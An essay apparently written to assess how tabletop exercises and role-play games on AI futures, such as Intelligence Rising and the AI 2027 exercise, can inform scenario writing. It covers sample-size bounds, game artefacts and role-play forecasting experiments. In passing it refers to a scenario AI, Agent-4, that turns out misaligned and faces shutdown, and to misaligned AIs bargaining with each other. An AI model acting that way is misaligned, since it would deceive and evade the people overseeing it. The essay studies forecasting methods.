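
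Another RAND report covers 26 games run from June 2025 to February 2026 with five scenarios. Both reports include a scenario called Business and Civil Society, so some games may appear in both. Together they cover between 26 and 52 distinct games.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise run in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials acted as members of their Cabinet during a crisis in which criminals use a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. In the second turn, a rival releases an equally capable model that anyone can download, so the government loses the influence it had over the first developer. The same six issues dominated all three discussions, including how to act against a company that the state itself had funded and promoted.

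| Series | Games | Players in each game |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising, private groups | 38 | 4 to 20, usually 8 to 12 |
| Intelligence Rising, conferences | 5 | 20 to 60 |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 11 to 14 |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | About 12 on average |
| Economic and societal impacts | 26 | Typically 10 to 16 |
| European cyber exercises | 3 | 15 to 20 |

RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page puts the total number of games in the hundreds. The reports described here cover at most 69 of them, and fewer if any game is counted twice. The reports are still useful for finding issues and arguments, but they can't be treated as a random sample of all the games.

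### States playing against states

RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game with a different purpose. Tsunami explores how developing and using AGI might change relations between countries while national leaders also deal with economic, military and cultural problems.

In a game between states, players can test moves that a single committee can only discuss. For example, if one player rejects another's treaty, the player who offered it has to decide whether to improve the offer or prepare for a conflict. A writer can also see whether a threat works on someone with reasons to resist it.

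The drawback is that sessions quickly diverge. If one group signs a treaty in the first turn and another starts a cyberwar, the Chinese players in the second turn face different problems. Twenty games give a writer 20 choices made from the start state, but perhaps only two or three made after a failed treaty. To study that later choice, organisers could begin several sessions just after a treaty has failed.

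### When a move never occurs

Writers sometimes draw conclusions from what players don't do. One AI 2027 author, for example, mentioned that no player in the team's sessions had used the countermeasures a reader suggested for Agent-4. Writers can calculate how much the absence of a move from 25 sessions rules out.

If the move's true rate is 20% per session, the chance of never seeing it in 25 independent sessions is 0.4% (0.8^25), so a rate of 20% is hard to reconcile with never seeing the move. If the true rate is 5%, that chance is 28%, so a rate of 5% remains quite believable.

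The 95% upper bound is the rate at which the chance of never seeing the move falls to exactly 5%:

1. The chance of no occurrence in 25 independent sessions is (1 - p)^25.

2. Set this equal to 0.05.

3. Take the 25th root of both sides, which gives 1 - p = 0.05^(1/25), or about 0.887.

4. Therefore p = 1 - 0.887, or about 11%.

Twenty-five independent sessions without the move are thus compatible with a rate of up to about 11%. A session counts only if a player had the opportunity to make the move. With the six relevant sessions assumed earlier for Agent-4's shutdown, the bound rises to 39%.

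#### When sessions resemble one another

The calculation also assumes that sessions are independent, which is unlikely when they share organisers, a start state or a kind of player. Correlation measures how closely results are related, from 0 for no connection to 1 when every session gives the same result.

Nobody has measured the correlation between these sessions, so the value of 0.2 used here is only an illustration. A standard formula from survey research converts the 25 sessions into a smaller effective number of independent ones:

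1. Each session has 24 others that it may resemble. Multiply 24 by the correlation of 0.2 to get 4.8.

2. Add 1 to get 5.8.

3. Divide 25 by 5.8. The result is about 4.3.

4. Use 4.3 in place of 25 in the earlier calculation. The bound is now 1 - 0.05^(1/4.3), or about 50%.

With this modest correlation, the organisers might still see 25 sessions in a row without the move, even if players make it in as many as half of such sessions.

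| Sessions without the move | Upper bound if independent | Effective number at a correlation of 0.2 | Upper bound at a correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% | 2.8 | 66% |
| 10 | 26% | 3.6 | 57% |
| 25 | 11% | 4.3 | 50% |
| 43 | 7% | 4.6 | 48% |

The formula was designed for averages, so it is only an approximation for an event that never happened in any session. The beta-binomial model, a more careful method, gives a bound of about 33% for 25 sessions with the same correlation, which is still nearly three times the bound for independent sessions.

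The table also shows that later sessions add little. At a correlation of 0.2, the formula never gives an effective number above five (1 divided by 0.2), however many sessions the organisers run. They would do better to let another team run the game with different facilitators and players than to run it another 18 times with the same facilitators and similar players. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also call for other teams to run it, so that researchers can compare lessons across teams and countries.

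#### The case of delayed deployment

In Intelligence Rising, no team that had built radically transformative AI ever delayed using it because of imminent safety concerns. The facilitator explicitly offered a team that choice in almost all of the games, so players did not simply fail to think of it.

If all 43 games had included the choice and were independent, the upper bound on the share in which a team delays would be about 7%. With a correlation of 0.2 between games, it would be 48%. The facilitators report that some players paused AI development earlier, before anyone had built AI this advanced, and that this often led to better outcomes. So it would be wrong to summarize the games as "players never pause", and a writer has to define "pause" before counting how often it happens.

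Even a very low bound would apply only to sessions like these. If players delayed in none of 1,000 independent games, the bound would be 0.3%, but a real company's directors might still delay because they face lawsuits, employees and lasting consequences.

### What a session record should contain

Others can check a writer's use of the sessions only if somebody keeps a record. For each session, it would need to include:

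- The start state exactly as the players received it, with the date of any change. Readers could then tell which sessions tested the same situation.

- The role sheets, meaning everything that the organisers told each player about the character's goals, powers and private information. For the AI, this includes its goal and the odds of drawing that goal.

- The moves in order, including secret ones and serious proposals that the players rejected. A rejected proposal shows that the players considered the option, which the absence of a move cannot.

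- The facilitator's rulings, with the odds chosen before each dice roll. A reader who disagrees with a ruling can then see which later events depended on it.

- The players' backgrounds, and how often each had played before. Smith and colleagues publish the numbers of officials, senior analysts and junior analysts in each run without naming anyone.

- Predictions that the writer makes before play, with probabilities and a clear definition of each event.

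Predicting a session's outcome in advance matters because the prediction can turn out to be wrong. Without one, a writer can find support for a draft in almost any session. If a pause collapses, the writer might take that as support for a story in which leaders never agree, or equally for one in which they agree once they can verify compliance.

**Example – Predicting a vote before play**

In an invented example, a writer's draft has a committee keep using a suspect AI. Before ten sessions of a committee game, the writer predicts that each group has a 70% chance of voting to keep using the AI, but only three of the ten groups do.

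If the prediction were right and the sessions were independent, a result of three or fewer would have about a 1% chance. The writer should conclude that the prediction was wrong about these players, then read their arguments to decide whether the draft is wrong too.

Under the Chatham House Rule, which applied to Kwa's session, organisers could publish moves and rulings without names, although in a small group they might have to describe players' backgrounds broadly. The work of keeping records may be a bigger obstacle than confidentiality. The Intelligence Rising facilitators had a form for every game but completed it for fewer than half, so organisers would probably need someone at each session whose only job is to take notes.

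## When game conditions drive the result

Even a complete record of moves and rulings may not show why a player made a choice. Someone acting as the US President might refuse a deal because a real President would refuse it, or because the round ends in four minutes. In the second case, the refusal is an artefact of the game, so a writer should not put it in a forecast.

A player's choice can reflect both the game's mechanics and a problem that real actors would face. Avin and colleagues designed a structured game in which players could research more and more technologies as play went on. Some players chose at random, some took the first option that seemed good enough, and others aimed for one distant technology. The designers attribute this partly to the game's mechanics, but suspect that real laboratories would face the same problem if AI sped up research.

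The table lists the conditions most likely to produce artefacts in AI exercises. "Shown" means that designers or players of an AI exercise have reported the effect. Nobody has measured the size of any of these effects.

| Game condition | Likely effect on a story | Evidence for the effect |
|---|---|---|
| The start state contains a race | More theft, retaliation and racing, fewer early agreements | Inferred |
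| Hours stand for months | More sudden moves, fewer laws and treaties | Partly shown: a key player ran out of attention |
| One person plays an institution | No disagreement inside governments or companies | Partly shown: splitting roles allowed new alliances |
| Mistakes cost players nothing | Often assumed to be recklessness | Inferred, and other games point both ways |
| People want an eventful game | Faster technology and more drama | Shown: designers sped up a game partly for this reason |
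| Organisers assign goals | Depends on the goals | Shown, but only by comparing two sessions |
| The facilitator helped write the scenario | Events move towards the draft | Facilitators' influence shown, its direction inferred |
| Players share a background or know the plot | Shared assumptions, and a plot that players repeat or avoid | Inferred |

### A race that has already begun

In the AI Futures Project's published exercise, the President's first decisions concern a rival that has just stolen an American company's most valuable product. The theft makes it easier to justify retaliation and harder to justify a treaty. Although every session included cyberattacks, we therefore cannot infer how often governments would launch them without a theft.

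Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group, disputes several premises of this start state in *Thoughts on AI 2027*. He expects the leading American companies to stay close together. He also doubts that China would have used up its intelligence assets to steal Agent-2 by February 2027, because he thinks Chinese leaders are broadly content to follow a little behind. If he is right, the game starts from the wrong situation, even if players respond to it realistically.

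Harms thinks the race will persist, though, and that China could well have blockaded Taiwan by August 2027. A game without the theft might therefore be just as violent.

Organisers could find out by running the game with the same roles from several starting situations. In one, the theft fails, and in another, China has caught up through its own research. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, a forum post, suggests a harsher starting situation, with a war over Taiwan as well as the wars over Ukraine and Iran. A commenter on the post points out that losing Taiwan's chips could leave the United States with about as much computing power as China. Neither OpenBrain nor DeepCent would then have a lead to give up if its AI turned out to be misaligned.

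### Hours that stand for months

If a 30-minute round covers three months, players have less than half a minute for each working day. A President can order a cyberattack in that time, but nobody can draft a law, negotiate an inspection regime or wait for a court to rule. Short rounds therefore favour sudden moves that one person can order alone.

It also makes people overlook things, as the distracted President at The Curve did.

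Players also behave differently when they believe their characters are short of time. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* on six runs of a RAND exercise called Two Moonshots, in which players advised the US government. Their advice depended on how much time they thought the country had. This finding concerns time within the scenario, but a fast exercise puts players under pressure from both scenario time and real time.

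These exercises compress time far more than a real crisis does. In October 1962, President Kennedy had six days between learning of Soviet missiles in Cuba and announcing a blockade, but in a game that covers three months per half hour, he would have had two minutes. Defenders of the method can fairly answer that real leaders also decide in a hurry and with poor information. A game that gave everyone a month to consider each move would put players under too little time pressure.

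Facilitators could move the game calendar quickly through routine months and slow it down when players are considering a treaty or a war. They could also run the whole game by message over several weeks, though busy officials might then drop out or hand the role to an assistant.

### One person as an institution

In Adler's session, one player represented the AI safety community, so it could not split into a faction that wanted to work with OpenBrain and another that wanted to shut it down. Similarly, a President can act with less opposition if nobody plays Congress, as can a chief executive if nobody plays the board. Stories based on such play will tend to give institutions clearer aims and faster decisions than real ones have.

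Avin and colleagues gave each organisation in their structured game two players. The US government had a President and a secretary of defense, and each company had a chief executive and a head of its AI laboratory. Players sometimes formed alliances below the top level, for example between heads of AI laboratories, which could not have happened if each company had been played by one person.

The same designers list their focus on powerful actors as a shortcoming. No one plays citizens, employees or marginalised groups, so a strike or mass protest happens only if the facilitator thinks of it.

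RAND's committee games show disagreement inside one government, but every player sits on that government's committee. An exercise for 8 to 14 people doesn't have enough players for one committee in Washington and another in Beijing. It could show such disagreement with fewer players by giving the President's player two advisers with conflicting duties, one of whom can delay an order for a turn.

### No cost for a reckless move

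The evidence that players act recklessly because they face no real consequences is weaker than it looks. Such recklessness seems natural to expect, though, and a writer who sees a player launch an invasion may discount it for that reason.

The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) compares how people and an AI acted as the US National Security Council in a simulated Taiwan Strait crisis. The people consistently tried to raise the stakes and signalled that they were willing to confront China directly, while the AI played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation.

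The human team may have been bold because it had nothing at stake. Comparing it with the AI cannot show that it was too bold, because the AI had nothing at stake either, and the AI's caution is no guide to what a real council would do.

Players in other games showed restraint. The political scientist Reid Pauly examined records of American Cold War wargames for his 2018 article *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* and found that experienced players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even though they faced no real consequences.

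A writer therefore can't correct for missing consequences just by making every character more cautious. Organisers could add a consequence, for instance by telling players at the start that they will have to defend their decisions in a mock congressional hearing. If players still invade as often as before, the lack of accountability probably wasn't why they invaded.

### The wish for an eventful game

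Avin and colleagues acknowledge that they compressed the timeline of their AI game partly "to create a more engaging and dramatic setting". Their other reasons were that nobody can realistically act out the politics of 2050 or 2100, that role-play works best where changes are large and uncertain, and that decision makers need to prepare in case AI does transform society within decades. They warn players about the fast timeline in every debrief, but someone who later reads a story based on the game doesn't hear that warning.

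The AI Futures Project bases the exercise's pace on its own forecast, and there is no sign that it sped the exercise up for entertainment. Players may still prefer interesting moves to dull ones, since few people would want to spend four hours commissioning reports as President, even though that may be realistic.

A game can be eventful and still run too smoothly. Harms describes AI 2027 as "unrealistically smooth" because it leaves out real-world disruptions, such as new tariffs on chips, a major terrorist attack or an important chief executive being exposed as a criminal. He compares this to the planning fallacy, people's tendency to expect projects to go to plan. He accepts that the authors know about the problem and that any particular disruption they added would be unlikely.

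Sessions might have corrected this, but only if the facilitator introduced events that no character chooses, such as an earthquake or a market crash. Players produce the plots and attacks that their characters would choose.

A deck of event cards would help, as long as the designers set the odds beforehand and include plenty of blank cards. To use invented figures, if each of ten kinds of disruption had a 5% chance of happening in any month, a nine-month game would average four or five disruptions. If a writer's notes from 25 sessions contain almost no disruptions, the sessions left out a large part of what slows real projects down.

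A good answer to these concerns is sometimes that a game need not be unbiased if writers use it only to find possibilities, just as nobody expects a brainstorming session to produce a representative sample. A writer can get a useful idea from a far-fetched game and check it by other means.

The answer has limits, because bias also affects which ideas come up. A game that begins after a theft will generate many forms of retaliation and no ways to prevent the theft. Readers may also mistake a game's suggestions for findings. Axios opened its report on Intelligence Rising by saying that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition. A game with competition built into its rules can only illustrate that alarm.

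### The goals that players receive

In one version of Intelligence Rising, a team wins if one of its scores, such as hard power, stays three points above the next highest for a full turn, or if it safely develops a transformative technology. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero or if anyone develops such a technology without enough safety work.

The scoring condition rewards players for being ahead of others. Suppose the American and Chinese teams consider a deal that raises both their scores by two points. The gap between them stays the same, so the deal brings neither team closer to winning on score, although both countries would be better off. Some of the racing in such a game therefore comes from the scoring. The conditions under which everybody loses discourage racing, and a writer would need to know how strongly each kind of condition influenced the players.

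The AI Futures Project's exercise has no known scores, but its players may still have two goals. Adler writes that participants try to achieve their characters' goals, and also hopes that their choices will lead to a peaceful ending. A player who shares that hope may compromise sooner than the character would, which would make cooperation too common.

The organisers made one government worried and competent in the game that resembled Plan A and a different one in the "Optimal China" game, and the winner changed too. This suggests that an assigned attitude can matter a great deal, but there was only one game of each kind, so chance or the particular players may explain part of the difference.

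One remedy is to have several specialists each write a role sheet for the same country, then assign the sheets at random. If China invades Taiwan under one sheet and negotiates under another, the sheet is determining the outcome, and the writer has to justify Beijing's motives in the story.

### Facilitators with a stake in the story

Professional wargamers have long worried about adjudication. In his 2013 article *Adjudication: The Diabolus in Machina of War Gaming*, Stephen Downes-Martin, who taught at the US Naval War College, argued that people who rule on moves in effect become players themselves. They decide what an attack destroys and how a population reacts, and these rulings can matter more than anything the official players do.

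Game conditions can also drive the results of AI exercises. Avin and colleagues acknowledge this about their free-form games, and the moderator's ruling on Taiwan in the Paris game that TIME attended is another example.

When the facilitator has also helped write the scenario, rulings are likely to favour the draft, even if the facilitator is trying to be fair. A person who has spent months working out why a Chinese cyberattack would fail will probably give such an attack poor odds. Nobody has shown that this happened in the sessions behind AI 2027. A conscientious author might instead overcorrect and make outcomes that differ from the draft too likely.

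Downes-Martin followed this with a 2014 article, *Your Boss, Players, and Sponsor*, on how those three groups can distort a game, deliberately or not. A well-known case is Millennium Challenge 2002, a very large American military exercise. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general commanding the enemy side, sank 16 American ships in a surprise attack. The controllers put the ships back into play and later restricted what his forces could do.

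Restarting made sense for training, since thousands of troops were waiting and could not train with a sunken fleet. But the exercise was also supposed to test new ideas about how to fight, and after the restrictions an American victory was poor evidence that those ideas worked.

The AI Futures Project has no pressure to please a military client, but it may feel pressure to get game results that support its published forecast.

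In *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006), Robert Rubel, also of the Naval War College, addresses the broader question of what anyone can learn from a game. He treats game results as indications, not proof. By that standard, a session in which China steals an AI company's model weights can indicate a weakness worth investigating, but confirming that the weakness exists requires examining the company's actual security.

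The AI Futures Project could reply that AI 2027 never relied on games for proof. It also used research and feedback from dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work. An expert reviewer who has never seen a session can still strike out an event that only a hurried player would have caused.

This is a substantial defence, and it applies to most of the conditions discussed here. It is weaker where reviewers and players make the same assumptions, and at least two of the named reviewers have also been players. The project has not reported which events reviewers rejected, so readers can't tell how many artefacts the reviewers caught.

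Organisers could do more with little extra work. Avin and colleagues ask players which rulings they dispute, and a facilitator could also write down the odds of likely moves before the session. The commenter on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* wants Kokotajlo's team to publish the rules of its exercise. Outsiders with no draft to defend could then run it.

### Players from one circle, and players who know the plot

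Players who hear about the AI Futures Project's exercise by word of mouth are likely to have friends in common and to have read the same things. They may also share a belief that AI will soon be very powerful.

The direction of the bias depends on who is playing. Avin and colleagues found that players reached agreements on AI safety more easily when they already leaned towards cooperation. Safety researchers may therefore agree to too many pauses, and defence officials to too few.

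AI 2027 was published in April 2025, so players in later exercises may also have read it. A player who remembers that Agent-4 turns out to be misaligned has a reason to distrust the AI, and a real official might not have that reason. Other players may avoid the published plot because they want to see something new.

Players' familiarity with AI 2027 can't have affected the sessions held before it was published, except where players had seen a draft. It matters more for the project's later scenarios. It is also somewhat realistic, since officials in a real crisis may have read AI 2027 too.

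Organisers can ask players before the session what they have read and what they expect to happen. If the session then follows those expectations closely, it may have added little to what a short questionnaire would have collected.

### A worked case: the President refuses a treaty

Suppose in one session the player acting as China's leader offers to stop training more powerful AI if the United States does the same, with inspectors on both sides. The player acting as the US President refuses. AI 2027's race ending contains a similar refusal, and a writer working on a new scenario wants to know whether to include one too.

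*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project scenario that presents Plan A, has the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project considers this plausible enough to aim for but does not necessarily expect it, so the writer cannot simply read the scenario to learn what the project believes will happen.

#### Real incentives that could explain the refusal

- **Relative power.** Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that a shared danger does not settle who keeps the lead, who inspects sites linked to the military, or how the two countries divide the gains. Plan A offers China access to algorithms and time to catch up. He thinks those concessions are the ones most likely to make a deal unacceptable in Washington. A deal that kept a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment.

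- **The value of being first.** In the Two Moonshots exercise, Predd and colleagues found that players who believed in a first-mover advantage gave more aggressive advice. A real President with the same belief would have a reason to turn the treaty down.

- **The lack of a way to coordinate.** A RAND study based on game theory suggests that countries will have incentives to speed up until they can build coordination mechanisms on a common understanding of the global risks. The model has no role-players, clock or facilitator, so none of those can have produced its result. Its builders still had to choose what each side wants, and they acknowledge that it leaves out some of the complexity of the real race.

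- **The President's character.** Harms calls President Trump "wildly unpredictable" and rejects AI 2027's picture of a President who listens to his advisers. If that is right, neither refusal nor acceptance follows reliably from the country's interests. A player who tries to give sensible reasons for every move will make the President too consistent.

#### Game conditions that could explain it

- Refusing takes one word, whereas accepting means working out terms, and the players have ten minutes.

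- The session began with a Chinese theft and an American lead, so the President's player has both a grievance and an advantage.

- The China player does not know what Beijing could realistically offer and makes a vague proposal.

- The facilitator has ruled that inspectors would catch cheating only half the time.

- No ally, senator or frightened voter is at the table to press for a deal.

- The President's player has read AI 2027 and remembers that the President in it refuses.

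A debrief would help sort these out, but changing the conditions is a better test because players do not always know why they did something. Few people would notice, or admit, that they turned down a treaty because it was nearly time for the break.

#### Four changes that would separate the explanations

| Change | If refusals become much rarer | If refusals continue |
|---|---|---|
| Three hours for the same months of play, instead of 30 minutes | Players had lacked the time to work out terms | Haste was probably not the main cause |
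| A start state with no theft and no clear American lead | The refusal depends on the theft or the lead, and the story has to justify them | The refusal does not depend on that situation |
| Specialists on Chinese policy playing China | Earlier players had made poor offers | Better offers do not overcome the American objections |
| An outside facilitator who has not read the draft | The original facilitator's rulings had discouraged a deal | Those rulings were probably not the main cause |

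Changing the start state alters the country's real incentives as well as the game, so the results from doing so need particular care. If Presidents refuse when they are ahead and accept when they are level, their refusals may be realistic. The writer then has to decide how likely an American lead is, which more sessions can't determine. Harms, for example, depicts the White House receiving reports in late 2027 that China is ahead.

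Giving players more time can also mislead the writer. If players accept a treaty after three hours of talks, the writer still has to ask whether two suspicious governments would keep talking for the weeks those hours represent.

For the third change, an AI would be a poor replacement for specialists whom organisers can't recruit. NSI tested an off-the-shelf system with a little extra prompting to see whether it could credibly imitate a state. The test suggests that such systems can be too rational and neglect a leader's psychology or a regime's interest in its own survival. Either factor could decide whether Beijing makes a serious offer.

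The changes may also work only in combination. Three hours of talks will achieve little if the China player has nothing to propose, and a specialist can't explain a complicated offer in ten minutes. Organisers should therefore vary the conditions together.

**Example – Four changes in 48 sessions**

This example uses invented refusal rates and assumes that sessions are independent.

1. Each of the four conditions has two settings, the original and the changed one. That gives 16 combinations (2^4).

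2. The organisers run each combination three times, which makes 48 sessions.

3. Every session counts towards all four comparisons. For turn length, 24 sessions have short turns and 24 have long ones, and the other three conditions are balanced between the two groups.

4. Suppose that the President refuses in 80% of sessions with short turns and 40% with long ones. A standard calculation shows that about 23 sessions per group give an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, so 24 are enough.

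Testing the conditions one at a time, with new sessions for each comparison, would take about 184 sessions (4 × 46). The combined design could still miss smaller effects. For example, the organisers would probably not detect it if long turns cut refusals only from 80% to 65%.

Forty-eight sessions is more than the AI Futures Project has reported in total, and half of them would need three hours for a single round. Other teams' games between states, such as RAND's Tsunami, could provide a partial check sooner. If their players also turn down such treaties, the refusals are less likely to be due to the habits of one group of organisers.

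A project with less time could test the treaty decision alone in two-hour sessions. Each group would receive a written history of the crisis, and the players would only have to negotiate. That would make dozens of runs possible, but players who have only read about a betrayal may find it easier to agree to the treaty than players who have spent an afternoon being lied to by someone at the table.

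## Tests of role-play as a way to predict decisions

Changing the conditions of a game can show why players refuse a treaty, but not whether a real President would refuse it. To test whether players' decisions match real ones, researchers need past conflicts and players who do not know the outcomes. Forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong designed a series of experiments this way.

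Role-play predicted decisions much better than the alternatives tested. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) combined the results for eight real conflicts. Groups of students who acted out a conflict reached the real decision 62% of the time. Game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, were right 31% of the time, as were students who read the material and used their own judgement. Random guessing would have been right 28% of the time.

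### How the experiments worked

The researchers used obscure conflicts or disguised the names, and generally left out answers from people who recognised a case. Everyone chose from the same list of three to six possible decisions. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts.

| Conflict and decision to predict | Chance | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
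| Artists' Protest: would the Dutch government give in to artists who wanted financial support? | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| 55% Pay Plan: would American football players strike, and for how long? | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Distribution Channel: would supermarkets agree to sell a manufacturer's appliances? | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telco Takeover: would one phone company buy another, and on what terms? | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
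| Zenith Investment: how many new plants would a steel company buy? | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Personal Grievance: how would an employee and her manager settle a dispute over her pay grade? | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Water Dispute: would Iraq attack Syria over the Euphrates, or would Syria release more water? | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses Dispute: how would striking nurses and their managers settle? | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
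| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The role-play figures come from 105 groups. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, describes how he ran the sessions:

1. Each player read one role description and took on that role.

2. Only then did the player read about the conflict.

3. Players formed groups with one person in each role. They could meet formally or talk in private, and could improvise as long as they stayed in character. Most groups had between half an hour and an hour.

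4. The group picked the option that matched its decision. If it ran out of time, the players wrote down what they thought it would have decided.

In the Nurses Dispute, two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator talked until they settled or had to stop. The role-plays had no dice and no facilitator to rule on moves.

Green wrote to 558 game theorists, and 21 sent back forecasts. They had no time limit and spent an average of nearly 40 minutes on each conflict. Those who spent longer did hardly any better, and in the combined results those with more than five years' experience did slightly worse than the rest.

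The results surprised people who work on conflicts and forecasting. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students and practitioners what to expect. Their median guesses were 50% for game theorists and 40% for student role-players.

### Imagining a role and acting it out

An author working alone who asks what the President would do about a stolen AI is using role thinking, which is more common than role-playing. Green and Armstrong (2011) tested this method in *Role Thinking* by asking forecasters to imagine themselves in each party's position and then predict the decision.

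Thinking about the roles without acting them out was barely more accurate than guessing, which would have been right 28% of the time. Naval postgraduate students, whom the researchers counted as experts, were right in 31% of 101 forecasts, and second-year university students were right in 33% of 107. When groups of novices took the roles in the same nine conflicts and dealt with one another, their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time.

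Specialist knowledge did not make up the difference. In *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green and Armstrong (2004) sent the eight conflicts to experts in the relevant subjects, such as industrial relations specialists for the employment disputes. The experts were right in 32% of 106 forecasts, compared with 29% for novices.

These experiments are the best evidence for using tabletop exercises when drafting a story like AI 2027. Its authors could think hard about each government and had feedback from over 100 people, but in the experiments neither hard thinking nor expertise helped much in predicting what people in a conflict would decide. However, reviewers of a draft can also correct facts and catch impossible steps, which the experiments did not measure.

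### Why interaction might help

Armstrong's explanation is that a forecasting method should work better the more closely it reproduces the situation. People who have to answer a real opponent reproduce more of a negotiation than someone reading about it.

Green and Armstrong add that conflicts are too complicated to think through. The parties react to each other many times and change as they do, and each party may also be arguing internally. A lone forecaster has to keep track of all this, while each player in a group only has to react to the latest offer.

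The psychologist George Wright suggested another reason in a 2002 commentary. According to a blog summary of that commentary, *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), Wright thought people have experienced conflicts in their own lives but do not see how that experience applies to a strike or a takeover until they are involved in one. That could explain why students did well at playing steel executives.

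The experiments don't show which explanation is right. Besides having roles, the role-playing groups differed from the other forecasters in that several people contributed to each answer and heard one another's arguments. Giving some groups the same time to discuss the case without assigning roles would show how much the roles add.

Green also reports that Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, had its executives play rival generators before a new market opened. The players behaved so differently from how the executives expected competitors to behave that the company ignored the exercise. A manager later said that the exercise had "already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost". This is one company's recollection, and companies whose exercises predicted wrongly have less reason to report them.

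### Weaknesses in the evidence

Role-play beat both alternatives in all eight conflicts, which would be unlikely if it had no advantage. Its average accuracy is much less certain, because there were only eight conflicts and accuracy ranged from 29% to 90%. If the eight were a random sample of conflicts, the 95% confidence interval for the average would be about 45% to 79%.

The conflicts were not a random sample. Green accepts that he may have favoured ones with plenty of available information, and that nobody can show them to be representative. He checked whether the selection was unfair to game theorists and found no sign that it was. Role-play cut the error rate by 49% in the four conflicts the game theorists found easiest and by 45% in the four they found hardest.

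The answer lists are a more serious problem. The researchers wrote most of them after the conflicts had ended, and the role-players knew they would have to match their decision to an option on the list. Players can infer from a list which outcomes somebody considers possible. A list also makes scoring easier than in an open-ended game. When five independent raters compared the options with what had happened, a majority found no complete match for three of the eight conflicts.

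To give credit for near misses, Green asked the same raters to score how useful each option would have been to someone planning ahead, on a scale from 0 to 10. Role-play still led with an average of 6.6, compared with 4.3 for game theorists and 4.1 for random choice. The ratings don't measure what the players would have done without a list of options.

Other objections concern the comparison with game theory:

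- **The game theorists may not have used game theory.** Five economics students rated the game theorists' descriptions of their methods, and gave them an average of only 2.2 out of 10 for applying it. The experiments compared role-play with game theorists' opinions rather than with their models.

- **Designing the role-play may take game theory.** According to the same blog summary, a critic named Bolton argued that an organiser needs it to set up the roles in the first place.

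- **One case favoured the game theorists.** In a sixth conflict from the 2002 study, about a drug company's board and a controversial drug, game theorists scored 84% and role-players 76%. Armstrong and Green later excluded it because one side, the consumers, had nobody playing it.

Bolton's point matters for AI exercises even if it does not vindicate game theory. Someone has to decide before play starts who takes part and what they know, and the players cannot correct a poor choice. Role-play had no advantage in the excluded case, where one side could not respond. This suggests that an AI exercise with no player for the public may lose the advantage for any decision that depends on how the public reacts.

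In *Embroiled in a conflict*, Green (2002) replied to his critics that none of their concerns threatened his conclusion. Armstrong (2002) also took a favourable view, pointing out in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgement* that forecasting studies seldom find such large improvements. But he had produced part of the data, so his assessment is not independent.

Most of the supporting evidence comes from Armstrong and Green. In *Role playing*, Armstrong (2001) reviewed earlier tests and found that role-play was right in 56% of 143 predictions, against 16% of 172 for unaided experts. Green's studies reuse some of the same results, so the studies and the review do not independently confirm each other. In 2005, Green found no such comparisons except his own and Armstrong's. A test on unresolved conflicts by researchers with no stake in the method would be more useful than another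 review.

### From a nurses' strike to a superintelligence

A session of the AI Futures Project's exercise resembles Green's sessions in one important way, because people with conflicting aims have to respond to each other. It differs in most of the ways that made his sessions easy to check:

| | Green's conflicts | The AI exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Starting situation | Real, as described by an informed observer | Taken from a forecast |
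| Decisions to predict | One | Many, each depending on earlier ones |
| Who decides the result | The players | The players, the facilitator and dice |
| The actors | Unions, managers, companies, governments | The same kinds, plus an AI better than any human |
| Correct answer | Known | Not known |

Students have never run a steel company, but they know what it is like to bargain and to resent an unfair offer. The experiments therefore support using role-play to predict a President's response to China more than to predict Agent-4's response to being shut down.

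A narrative forecast also has to predict several decisions in a row correctly. At the accuracy Green found, and if errors are independent, the chance of getting four right is about 15% with role-play (0.62^4) and 1% with unaided judgement. Role-play would still be far more accurate, but the resulting story would probably be wrong.

Repeating a session helps in some cases. When Green took the most common decision among the role-playing groups as a single forecast, it was right for seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists' most common forecast.

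The exception was the Artists' Protest, in which the government gave the artists what they wanted but the role-players most often chose a milder outcome. More groups of the same kind would probably have chosen it too, making the forecaster more confident in a wrong answer. Repetition only removes mistakes that differ from group to group, so it would not correct one that most groups share, such as underrating how willing a government is to give in.

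Other methods may be useful where role-play is weak. In his doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, Green (2021) found that experts did better than chance when they compared a conflict with similar past cases in a structured way, though less well than student role-players. An author could use this method for a treaty or a theft of secrets, but there are no good past cases for two misaligned AIs making a bargain.

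### Vivid stories and inflated probabilities

Role-play can suggest the right decision and still leave the author too confident in it. Green and Armstrong describe two habits, identified in earlier psychological research, that could cause this. People tend to overestimate the likelihood of events that are easy to imagine, and to treat a best guess about the early stages of a chain of events as certain.

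Suppose an author thinks a theft has a 60% chance of happening, the theft would have a 60% chance of leading to a cyberattack, and the cyberattack would have a 60% chance of leading to an invasion. The chance of all three happening is about 22%. An author who has just watched players go through the theft and the cyberattack may think only about the final step and put the chance of an invasion at 60%.

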